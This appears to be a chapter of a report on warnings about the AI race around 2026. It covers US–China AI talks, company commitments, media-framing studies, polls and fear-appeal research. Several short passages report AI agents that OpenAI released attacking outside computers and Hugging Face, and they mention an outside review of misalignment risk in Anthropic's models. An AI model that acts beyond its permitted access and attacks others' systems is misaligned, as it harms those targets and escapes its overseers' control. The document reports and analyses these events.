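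The second difference could confuse people. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term. So when Trump told the UN that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", he was probably talking about AI in general. An American official can now promise to cooperate on superintelligence without meaning anything that Tegmark or Yudkowsky would call superintelligence.

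Berkowitz notes that some people compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages traveled between them. It lowered the risk of accidental war, but both sides kept building missiles.

An AI channel could help in a similar way. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could prevent a dangerous response. Rendall and colleagues worry about this kind of error. But a government can only report what it knows about. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents had done in July, so the American government would have had nothing to report during that time.

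The agreement also left out most practical details. Berkowitz writes that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Chinese negotiators seem to have seen the same gaps. People involved in the talks told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The account's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists what the two countries would have to settle: a shared definition of a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to include, and what to do about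 a side that fails to report. An agreement on all that would be a modest form of verification, but it would not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

### What happened in November

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had also given November as the date of the next round. After the summit, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to keep talking, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held the promised session.

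IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on November 10 that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that the two governments had nothing to announce. The same day, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

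Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. It was their third meeting of the year, and they also had trade, farm exports and Iran to discuss. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At the wider summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi asked that the two countries coordinate on preventing AI risks, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific mechanism (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

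The clearest result concerned weapons, as Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second, narrower wording would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small engagement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

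The agreement goes further than the two countries' earlier promise about nuclear weapons, and it could prevent some of the accidents that a military race might cause. It does not address how fast companies build more capable systems, which was Amodei's concern in September.

In the same interview, Bessent defended the race, saying that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centers abroad. The two governments were therefore discussing shared dangers while the United States was trying to slow down only China.

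On November 24, the Chinese business publication Caixin ran an article by Gilad Abiri, the law professor who argued that dropping safety rules makes no country safer. He wrote that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption beside the article still listed the next dialogue for November. The presidents are to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

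### What the companies did

Amodei's first step has made the most progress. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). The company cannot veto what they report, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

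Before September, neither company had publicly offered outsiders this much access on such terms, and the change took only two months. Admitting evaluators was also the easiest part of the plan, because a company can do it without falling behind its rivals.

An early outside review by METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This supports Amodei's case for pacing, because if limited ability keeps the models safe, each more capable model removes some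 of that protection.

The companies kept releasing more capable models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model family, on October 12. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, less than two months after its chief executive asked for a slowdown. By early December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) listed results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model OpenAI released on September 3.

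On November 18, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) named Max Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl among the signatories. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

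Some signatories were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so the number of signatures measures how many people object to Anthropic's position, not how many want it to slow down. The charge of inconsistency is fair as a description, since Anthropic does warn against what it is helping to build. Amodei responds that staying out would leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that a slowdown has to be coordinated to work. The signatories find this defense unsatisfying because any competitor in a race could offer it, but it may be true for the same reason.

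No public measurement shows that AI development slowed between September and early December. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, which suggests the opposite. But models released in the autumn reflect decisions that companies made months earlier, so a slowdown that began in September might not be visible until 2027. Even then, it would be hard to see if progress "will still seem fast", as Amodei expects. The evaluators now inside Anthropic are better placed than outsiders to notice a change of pace, but they can hold the company to a limit only if it has set one.

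## How far the warnings reached news coverage and the public

Less than four weeks after Amodei asked AI companies to slow down, the Associated Press published *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The article reported that even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and that President Trump had pushed back because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage. Researchers could count this article as coverage of the warnings, the race story, both or neither, depending on their method.

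The simplest method is to count phrases. A search for "race" would find the AP article, but only because it mentions "major political races" before the midterm elections. Its sentence about China doesn't use the word. In a frame analysis, the pace of AI would be the problem, regulation the remedy, and the fear of China an objection. Counting quoted sources gives another result, because they include a science teacher in Utah who is frustrated by the lack of regulation and a truck driver in Minnesota who worries that self-driving trucks will take his job, and neither comment is about a race.

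An article can also report a warning while still presenting AI development as a race. In September, ABC News covered the call for a slowdown largely as a problem of competition with China.

Republished stories also make coverage hard to measure. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) is the same AP article under a new headline. Researchers studying what journalists write should count it once, but those studying how many people could have read it should count every copy. Most researchers remove duplicates, so their results measure what newsrooms produce better than what the public sees.

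### Race language before ChatGPT

The largest count of race language covers the years before any of the eight cases. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They identified a competition frame by looking for AI within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik" and "rivalry", and compared it with three other frames.

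| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but more than 95 percent of the articles about AI used none of them, and many were plain financial reporting. The 20-character rule probably misses a good deal, since a journalist can describe a race at length without putting "AI" right next to one of the listed words.

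PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, was the biggest source of competition language, with 380 uses. That was more than the New York Times, CNN and Fox News combined. Companies and other organizations therefore wrote much of this language themselves, and some of it was about ordinary business rivalry.

The count doesn't distinguish articles that urge America to win an arms race from articles that warn against one. The competition frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015. That July, AI researchers published an open letter warning against a military AI arms race, and a news report on the letter could have counted under that frame. Imbrie and colleagues put phrases such as "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" under the killer robots frame, along with the laws of war. A warning about a deadly race could therefore fall under either frame or both, and the count can't be used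 to identify such warnings.

An earlier study, CSET's *Mainframes*, came closer. It searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, and sorted each use of the competition frame by its purpose: to motivate a change, to explain the state of the world, or to criticize the frame itself. Most uses were explanations, but a growing share were motivation or critique. Those two were more common in Defense One, which mixes news with opinion, than in Reuters.

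Even these categories don't fit the counter-narratives well. A coder would clearly count Ó hÉigeartaigh as a critic of the frame, but might well put Tegmark under "motivation", the same category as a senator who wants a bigger defense budget.

In *A 'New Arms Race'?*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) compared 3,055 texts from the Washington Post and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, using lists of words and names to identify frames. The Washington Post was more critical of AI, while the South China Morning Post presented it more as a driver of economic growth and global influence. But criticism of AI is much broader than criticism of the race, and can include reports on biased software or reports that Chinese AI threatens America. The South China Morning Post is also published in English, so it is a poor guide to what most people in mainland China read.

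### More warnings after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* is better evidence on warnings, because it covers the six months before and the six months after the chatbot's launch. The second period ended on May 31, 2023, late enough to include Harris's NBC interview and the pause letter. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites.

The researchers used "frame" in the linguistic sense of the type of situation that a word calls to mind. The verb "warn", for example, implies a speaker and something to warn about. Software labeled the frames in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and the share of the "warning" frame roughly tripled.

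The volume of coverage grew much more than the share of articles with danger language. The sample contains about 132 articles a month before ChatGPT's launch and 842 a month after it. Given the shares above, about 50 articles a month used danger language before the launch and about 377 did after, more than seven times as many. Some of that growth may be an artifact of the search method, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages.

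They also read 400 of the danger sentences themselves, half from each period. One coder found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other coder's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from particular abuses, such as fraud. Broad or unspecified threats from AI, which probably include most warnings about losing control, also became about twice as common. The pause letter and the other warnings that spring probably contributed, but ChatGPT itself gave journalists many reasons to worry, and the study can't separate the two effects.

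Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied a longer period of coverage and compared regions. They collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Unlike the sample of free websites, theirs includes the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. They asked two language models for the moral of each story, then reduced each moral to a few keywords. In a check of 100 articles, people rated 96 percent of one model's keywords and 82 percent of the other's as at least moderately relevant.

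North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral. Words such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed" were more typical of them, and words such as "progress", "cooperation" and "competitiveness" were less typical. The result for "competitiveness" suggests that the need to compete was a less typical lesson in North America than elsewhere, though it does not show how often American papers drew that lesson.

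Piper and Pearman attribute most of the difference to the general negativity of North American news. They compared the AI articles with 4,000 articles, from the same outlets, that mentioned AI only in passing or not at all. In North America, 33.1 percent of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8 percent of the others. After they adjusted for sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. On this reading, the warnings reached American readers partly because American papers favor bad news in general.

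That explanation is plausible but less certain than it looks from the numbers. Under the instructions printed in the paper, the language models judge how each story presents AI, not how gloomy the story is. A story that presents AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for one removes much of the other. For a comparison article that hardly mentions AI, the models' answer may not mean much.

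The category of caution is also broad, covering fairness, privacy, safety, trust and security. It could include an article on hiring software, one on human extinction and perhaps even one urging America to protect its lead.

### Where the race disappears in the results

One study did include the race as a danger in its list of risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 12,385 articles describing harm from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a catalog of risks compiled at MIT. The catalog's entry on "competitive dynamics" covers developers or states in an AI race who become more likely to release unsafe systems, which is almost exactly the race to the bottom.

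But they reported results only for the broader category, which also includes job losses, inequality, weak regulation and environmental damage. That category appeared in 37.4 percent of the American articles. Their method could have flagged at most that share for the race, and the true share must be far lower, since job losses alone would account for a great many of the articles.

The fear of losing control is easier to find. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 articles from 27 countries by the kinds of AI harm they described. Existential risks, which include extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.24 percent of them, compared with 50.6 percent for societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation. The articles on existential risk number about 1,180, or fewer than 3 percent of the 42,853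 articles about AI that the researchers started with. These figures are approximate, because in a test the model put about one harm in seven into a clearly wrong category.

Existential risks appeared in 9.1 percent of the articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. In the study of six countries, right-leaning American outlets that covered AI safety tended to write about extinction or loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable systems. Conservative readers were therefore at least as likely as liberal ones to see the most extreme warnings, which may help explain why Steve Bannon and progressive politicians supported similar demands.

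None of these studies separately measures the claim that the race is the danger. They show that race language was uncommon between 2012 and 2020, that warnings about AI multiplied after ChatGPT, and that extinction made up a small part of the coverage of harm up to 2024. Headlines and individual stories are the only basis for estimating how often journalists connected the danger to the competition. The studies also stop before the congressional commission proposed its AGI Manhattan Project in November 2024, so they don't cover the last four of the eight cases.

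A study that settled the question would cover 2023 to 2026 and include television transcripts and republished stories. For each item, two people working separately would record:

- whether it mentions a race, and whether the competitors are companies or countries
- whether it presents losing the race or the race itself as the main problem
- who makes that claim, and whether anyone disputes it
- whether it mentions a way to slow the competition or end it

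The main practical problem is that the warning is rare. If it appeared in 1.3 percent of articles about AI, the same share as all competition language in 2020, a random sample of 2,000 articles would contain about 26 examples, too few to compare eight cases. Researchers would have to sample more heavily in the weeks around each event, or have a language model find likely articles for people to check. An easier first step would be to re-sort the 36,793 descriptions of harm that Allaham and colleagues collected for their study of six countries and count the ones about competitive dynamics.

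### The eight cases compared

Until someone does this work, the best comparison combines figures that measure different things. A signature takes more effort than a YouTube view, and a headline may reach millions of people who don't read any further.

| Warning | Evidence of reach | How the race appeared |
|---|---|---|
| "Race to recklessness" | National television; 3.4 million YouTube views by April 2024 | The cause of the problem, among companies only |
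| Pause letter | News around the world; 27,565 signatures by May 2023 | In five of nine early headlines |
| "Suicide race" | Essays in TIME, a conference talk and statements from Tegmark's institute | The main danger, mostly in Tegmark's own words |
| Moloch and the prisoner's dilemma | Podcasts, a TED talk and magazines | The main danger, with nobody in charge |
| Replies to the AGI Manhattan Project | An institute's website, an academic paper and a guest commentary | The main danger, while most news reports presented a contest with China |
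| "Dangerous fiction" | Mostly specialist publications and policy papers | A false belief that could come true |
| Treaty or ban | National newspapers and television; more than 50,000 signatures | In none of eight headlines about the Sanders–Casar bill |
| September 2026 slowdown call | National news and public replies from both governments | The reason companies can't stop, or a contest with China |

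The pause letter, the calls for a ban and the September slowdown call seem to have reached the most people through the news. They came from people who were already famous or powerful, and their requests were short enough to fit in a headline. The warnings that had most to say about the race itself, such as the reply in "The Manhattan Trap" and Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay, reached much smaller audiences. Their arguments are harder to report because they take several paragraphs to explain.

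Eight cases are too few to prove a rule. A simpler explanation is that journalists report events, and an argument in an academic paper isn't an event. The NBC interview is also an exception, since Harris explained the competition to a mass audience in a few minutes without a new event or a celebrity.

The September call shows that news coverage of a warning can also spread the race story. Journalists reasonably included Trump's reply, which was shorter than the call, so people who had never heard of either position heard both together.

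The warnings also lack a shared vocabulary. For *International AI Narratives Research*, Stone (2024) collected 300,000 words of public talk about AI from Europe, Britain and the United States, including talk by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and members of the public. Stone found that speakers from industry repeatedly used the same metaphor, a journey that is also a race, while campaigners and academics used many metaphors without settling on one. The eight cases fit this description, since their authors call the same competition reckless, suicidal, demonic and fictional. Each word may suit its audience, but none is repeated often enough to become a slogan.

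People who want America to win the AI race also pay to spread their message. Transformer reports that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 warning that the United States was in an AI race with China. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favor the industry and opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain "global AI superiority". Studies of news articles don't count advertisements, so they probably understate how often Americans hear the race story.

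### What the public wants

Despite all this promotion, 64 percent of American adults said in a September 2026 poll that AI in the United States was developing too fast, while 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent found it too slow. The AP article drew on this poll, which Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The AP-NORC Center, which the news agency runs with a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between September 24 and 28. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

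Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too fast", as did 54 percent of Republicans, even though President Trump had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier. Only 31 percent of adults approved of how he was dealing with AI. However, only 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more on the subject, while 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither.

One poll can't show whether opinion had moved, so these results can't be credited to the warnings, even though the poll came two weeks after Amodei's essay and within days of the Sanders–Casar bill. People may also think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to a race or to losing control, such as the truck driver's fear for his job. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another poll that September, described Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned about jobs.

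According to the CBS headline, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's "pacing" than to a pause. The public seems to want stricter limits on superintelligence. In late October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The two results are compatible, because a person can want ordinary AI to develop slowly and superintelligence not to be built at all. The voters who opposed *companies* building it could also include some who would rather the government did, as the congressional commission's supporters might.

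Similar preferences appear outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries in which people chose between sets of rules for AI that differed in several ways, which shows what matters most to them when they can't have everything. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The last preference matters most for a race between countries. But respondents didn't have to choose between safety and winning, and giving up some innovation is a smaller sacrifice than letting a rival country win.

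### What happens when China comes in

The AP-NORC poll asked Americans how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. This is some evidence that the public gives competition with China, the central goal of the race story, much less weight than human control of AI.

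Respondents rated each goal separately, however, so nobody had to give up one for another. If 80 percent rated human control highly and 45 percent rated competing with China highly, at least 25 percent must have rated both highly. These people would be the most interesting to question further, because a slowdown might force them to choose, and we can't tell from their ratings which goal they would give up.

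The answer would probably depend heavily on the wording. Consider three questions a pollster could ask:

1. Should AI companies slow down?
2. Should American companies slow down even if Chinese companies do not?
3. Should the United States and China both slow down if each can check on the other?

The first question doesn't mention China, so respondents have to guess whether it would slow down too. The second describes holding back alone, and the third describes joint restraint, the cooperative outcome in a stag hunt. Someone could consistently answer no to the second and yes to the third. A politician who reads only that "Americans want to slow AI" can't tell whether they would support a law like the Sanders–Casar bill, which would bind American companies first, or only a treaty.

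Comparing the first two answers would show how much support depends on China's behavior. The second assumes that China would carry on regardless, which is one of the points in dispute, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the public's "real" opinion just because it sounds tougher.

### Would the counter-narrative change anyone's mind?

A poll also can't show how people respond to hearing that the race itself is the danger. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments did not compare a story about winning the race with a warning about it. The seven-country experiment varied the proposed rules but not the story about AI.

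*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that AGI was almost absent from them. About 12 percent, or some 31 studies, used survey experiments, a method researchers could also use to study attitudes to AGI.

A good test would randomly assign people to four groups. The first would read that America must beat China to advanced AI, the second that the race could end in a machine nobody controls, the third both claims, and the fourth something unrelated. Everyone would then answer the second and third questions above. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups. That is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more.

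The group that read both claims would matter most, because its reading would be closest to what people saw in the news in September 2026. If its members answered like those who had read only about beating China, campaigners would gain little from coverage that also included Trump's reply.

The researchers should also ask everyone how likely they think it is that China is racing to build superintelligence. That would test the objection that talk of a "suicide race" makes people more likely to believe there is one. If the second group became more afraid of superintelligence but also more convinced that China was racing to build it, the warning would be undermining its own purpose.

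## What exits the warnings offered, and the charge of fatalism

The eight warnings all describe a harmful competition, but they disagree about what causes it and who could end it.

| Warning | What drives the race | Who is to blame | Exit proposed | Who must act first | What has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Race to recklessness" | Fear of losing users and investors | Incentives, more than any one company | Slower public release; later, liability and international limits | Companies together, then lawmakers | A Senate forum, but no joint slowdown |
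| Pause letter | Competition among AI companies | The companies | A six-month pause | Companies, or governments if they refused | No company paused |
| "Suicide race" | Failure to see that the winner loses control | Leaders who misunderstand, and lobbyists | Safety standards, then a worldwide moratorium on AGI | Each government at home | Some national rules, but no moratorium |
| Moloch and the prisoner's dilemma | Rewards for cutting corners | Nobody | Coordination, mostly unspecified | Usually unspecified | Nothing specific |
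| Replies to the AGI Manhattan Project | Fear that a rival state gets there first | Advocates of racing | A verified agreement not to build superintelligence | Washington and Beijing | No agreement, and no crash program either |
| "Dangerous fiction" | A mistaken belief about China | Those who promote the belief | Dropping the story, regulating at home and talking to Beijing | Washington | Talks, but no federal law |
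| Treaty or ban | The pursuit of superintelligence | Its developers | Prohibition | Congress, or the two superpowers | A bill and a draft treaty |
| September 2026 call | Distrust between rivals, and AI that speeds up AI research | The whole industry | Pacing, with outside checks | Companies, then democracies | Evaluators inside two companies; a US–China incident channel |

Everyone can keep competing while taking the steps in the last column. No company or government has yet accepted a binding limit that might make it lose its place in the race.

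Disagreement over who must act first has also become an obstacle. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Beijing then dismissed the American debate as fear-mongering.

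### The charge

Critics can accuse these warnings of fatalism in two ways. First, if an impersonal competition causes the danger, nobody is responsible for it and there is nobody to ask to stop, so the audience may give up. Second, if everyone is trapped in the competition, a company can use that as its excuse to carry on. According to AI Impacts, people use the importance of winning to justify moving fast despite great harm to others, and also to justify not even trying to persuade their rivals, who they presume will not change their minds.

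Companies have used this reasoning. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy and attributed the change to "a collective action problem", because the total risk depends on several developers. Alexander makes the same argument about Moloch. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

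A month earlier, in an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei had described the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Quartz).

In September, Martin wrote of "a collective fatalism in the industry", the belief that if people can invent a technology, sooner or later someone will. Martin came to the Council on Foreign Relations from the Treasury, not from an AI company, and he offers this as his own view rather than a survey result. The belief proves less than it seems to, because "sooner or later" could mean 2030 or 2090, and the difference would matter a great deal to people alive today. Even pacing, the industry's preferred remedy, assumes that people can change the date.

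In "Making Sense of the Death Race", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a more cynical version, in which someone who expects others to build a fatal machine anyway decides they might as well get rich first. They think such explanations often oversimplify how people behave, but that this one may be partly true.

Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful companies, even though the argument is convenient for it. As with the pause letter, the better test is how a company responds to rules that would also bind its rivals. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on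 safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. Those safeguards are useful, but a company can't reasonably complain about the lack of a common rule if it opposes one.

OpenAI also paused parts of its work on its most advanced models after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It didn't wait for its rivals, so a company can slow down a little by itself, at least after an incident like this.

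### The reply

Calling something a coordination failure implies that coordination would fix it, as an inspector would have fixed the roofers' problem. Nearly every campaign in the table also named a remedy. The exception is the popular use of Moloch, where people often describe the trap without proposing a way out.

The trap does not excuse everyone in it either. A roofer who can't afford to be the only one using scaffolding can still support hiring the inspector, and he deserves blame if he campaigns against it.

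In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger described people at AI companies as "desperate" for something to defuse the race. They generally don't believe anything can, he said, "and I think that's the mistake". He suggested controlling the supply of computer chips, because nobody could continue at the present pace without enormous numbers of them.

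Harris, who thinks that calling the race inevitable helps to make it so, has also pointed out an inconsistency in the usual objection about China. In a November 2025 interview on The Diary of a CEO, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that people agree nobody can control the AI that companies are building, then worry that China will build it, as though the Chinese version would be controllable. This is a good answer to someone who is sure that control will fail, but someone who thinks it might succeed can still worry about who would have that control.

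The reply to the charge has a gap, though. Showing that coordination would work does not show that anyone can bring it about. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute tried to close this gap during the UN meetings in September. He said the week's calls for action should dispel the idea that "AI-driven dystopia and death are inevitable". Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to do four things at once:

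- license AI systems before development and again before release
- make companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if it is serious
- halt the most dangerous work, particularly recursive self-improvement
- shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of the national market

The last of these matters most for the charge of fatalism, because a government can do it without waiting for Washington or Beijing. The European Union could put real pressure on a company this way, but a small country could apply very little. The measure would not directly affect a dangerous system that a company kept in-house and never sold.

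### Whether the remedies reached readers

News coverage conveyed the simplest requests, since the sampled headlines about the pause letter and the Sanders–Casar bill all mentioned a pause, a ban or something similar. Readers learned much less about how a limit would bind China, which they would need to know to answer Bessent.

Journalists also drew opposite lessons from one text. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, used his headline to recommend Amodei's January essay "more for his remedies than his warnings". Quartz took from the same essay the "uncomfortable thesis" that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* reported a widespread belief, even among people who think AI could destroy humanity, that slowing down would let China pull ahead.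 Nobody has counted how often articles about the race include a way out, so these examples show only that both kinds of coverage exist.

### What fear does to an audience

Leaving out a remedy might matter a good deal, because campaigners worry that frightened people stop listening. Harris said on a podcast, transcribed by The Great Simplification (2026), that people feel overwhelmed by the risks of AI "and then they shut down". Psychologists have spent decades studying fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into acting, mostly using warnings about disease. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Kim Witte and Mike Allen, found that these messages can lead people to protect themselves or to avoid the subject. Behavior changed most when a strong threat came with a convincing remedy.

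*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), now the central study, combined 127 articles covering more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations toward what the message recommended. The average person who received the frightening message ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

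The effect was 0.43 when the message included an efficacy statement, which tells people that the recommended action works or that they can take it. Without one, it was 0.21. Fear therefore works about half as well without a remedy, contrary to the common claim that it works only with one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which it backfired. They also found that very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 comparisons tested this. If that holds for AI, a campaign that already has people worried would gain more by explaining its remedy than by making the danger sound worse.

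Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of reassurance. The effect was 0.35 when the message told people that the remedy works and 0.18 when it did not. Telling people that they could carry out the remedy themselves made no clear difference. This is encouraging for campaigns about AI, since hardly anyone can slow the race personally, but a campaigner can still argue that a law or treaty would. The two studies share an author and many of the same experiments, so they are not independent.

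These results may apply only partly to AI. About 80 percent of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons were about health. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it regardless of what others do, while a letter to a senator helps only if many other people act too. Messages about the environment are a closer match, but the evidence on them conflicts. Bigsby and Albarracín put the effect at 0.06, while Tannenbaum and colleagues put it at 0.24 for environmental and social subjects, with a range of uncertainty from 0.02 to 0.45. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found a larger effect for actions that people take once (0.43) than for actions they have to repeat (0.21), which suggests that such messages suit a petition better than a campaign lasting years.

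Most of these experiments also measured what people said they would do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behavior. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

### Studies of messages about AI

A few researchers have tested the effects of warnings about AI. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans, conducted for a master's dissertation at Oxford. One group read a frightening article about AI, one read a hopeful article about efforts to reduce the risk, one read a mixture, and a fourth served as a control. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause the most, and readers who felt hopeful were less inclined to support one. All three articles raised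 support for a federal regulator by similar amounts, and believing that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than fear in support for a regulator.

The last result fits the health research. The pause result suggests that hope is different from confidence in a remedy, since someone who reads that experts are already dealing with a problem may see less need for a pause. But the study used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles may explain the results. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

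*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public, and we can't tell from a higher risk estimate whether they left wanting to do anything about the risk.

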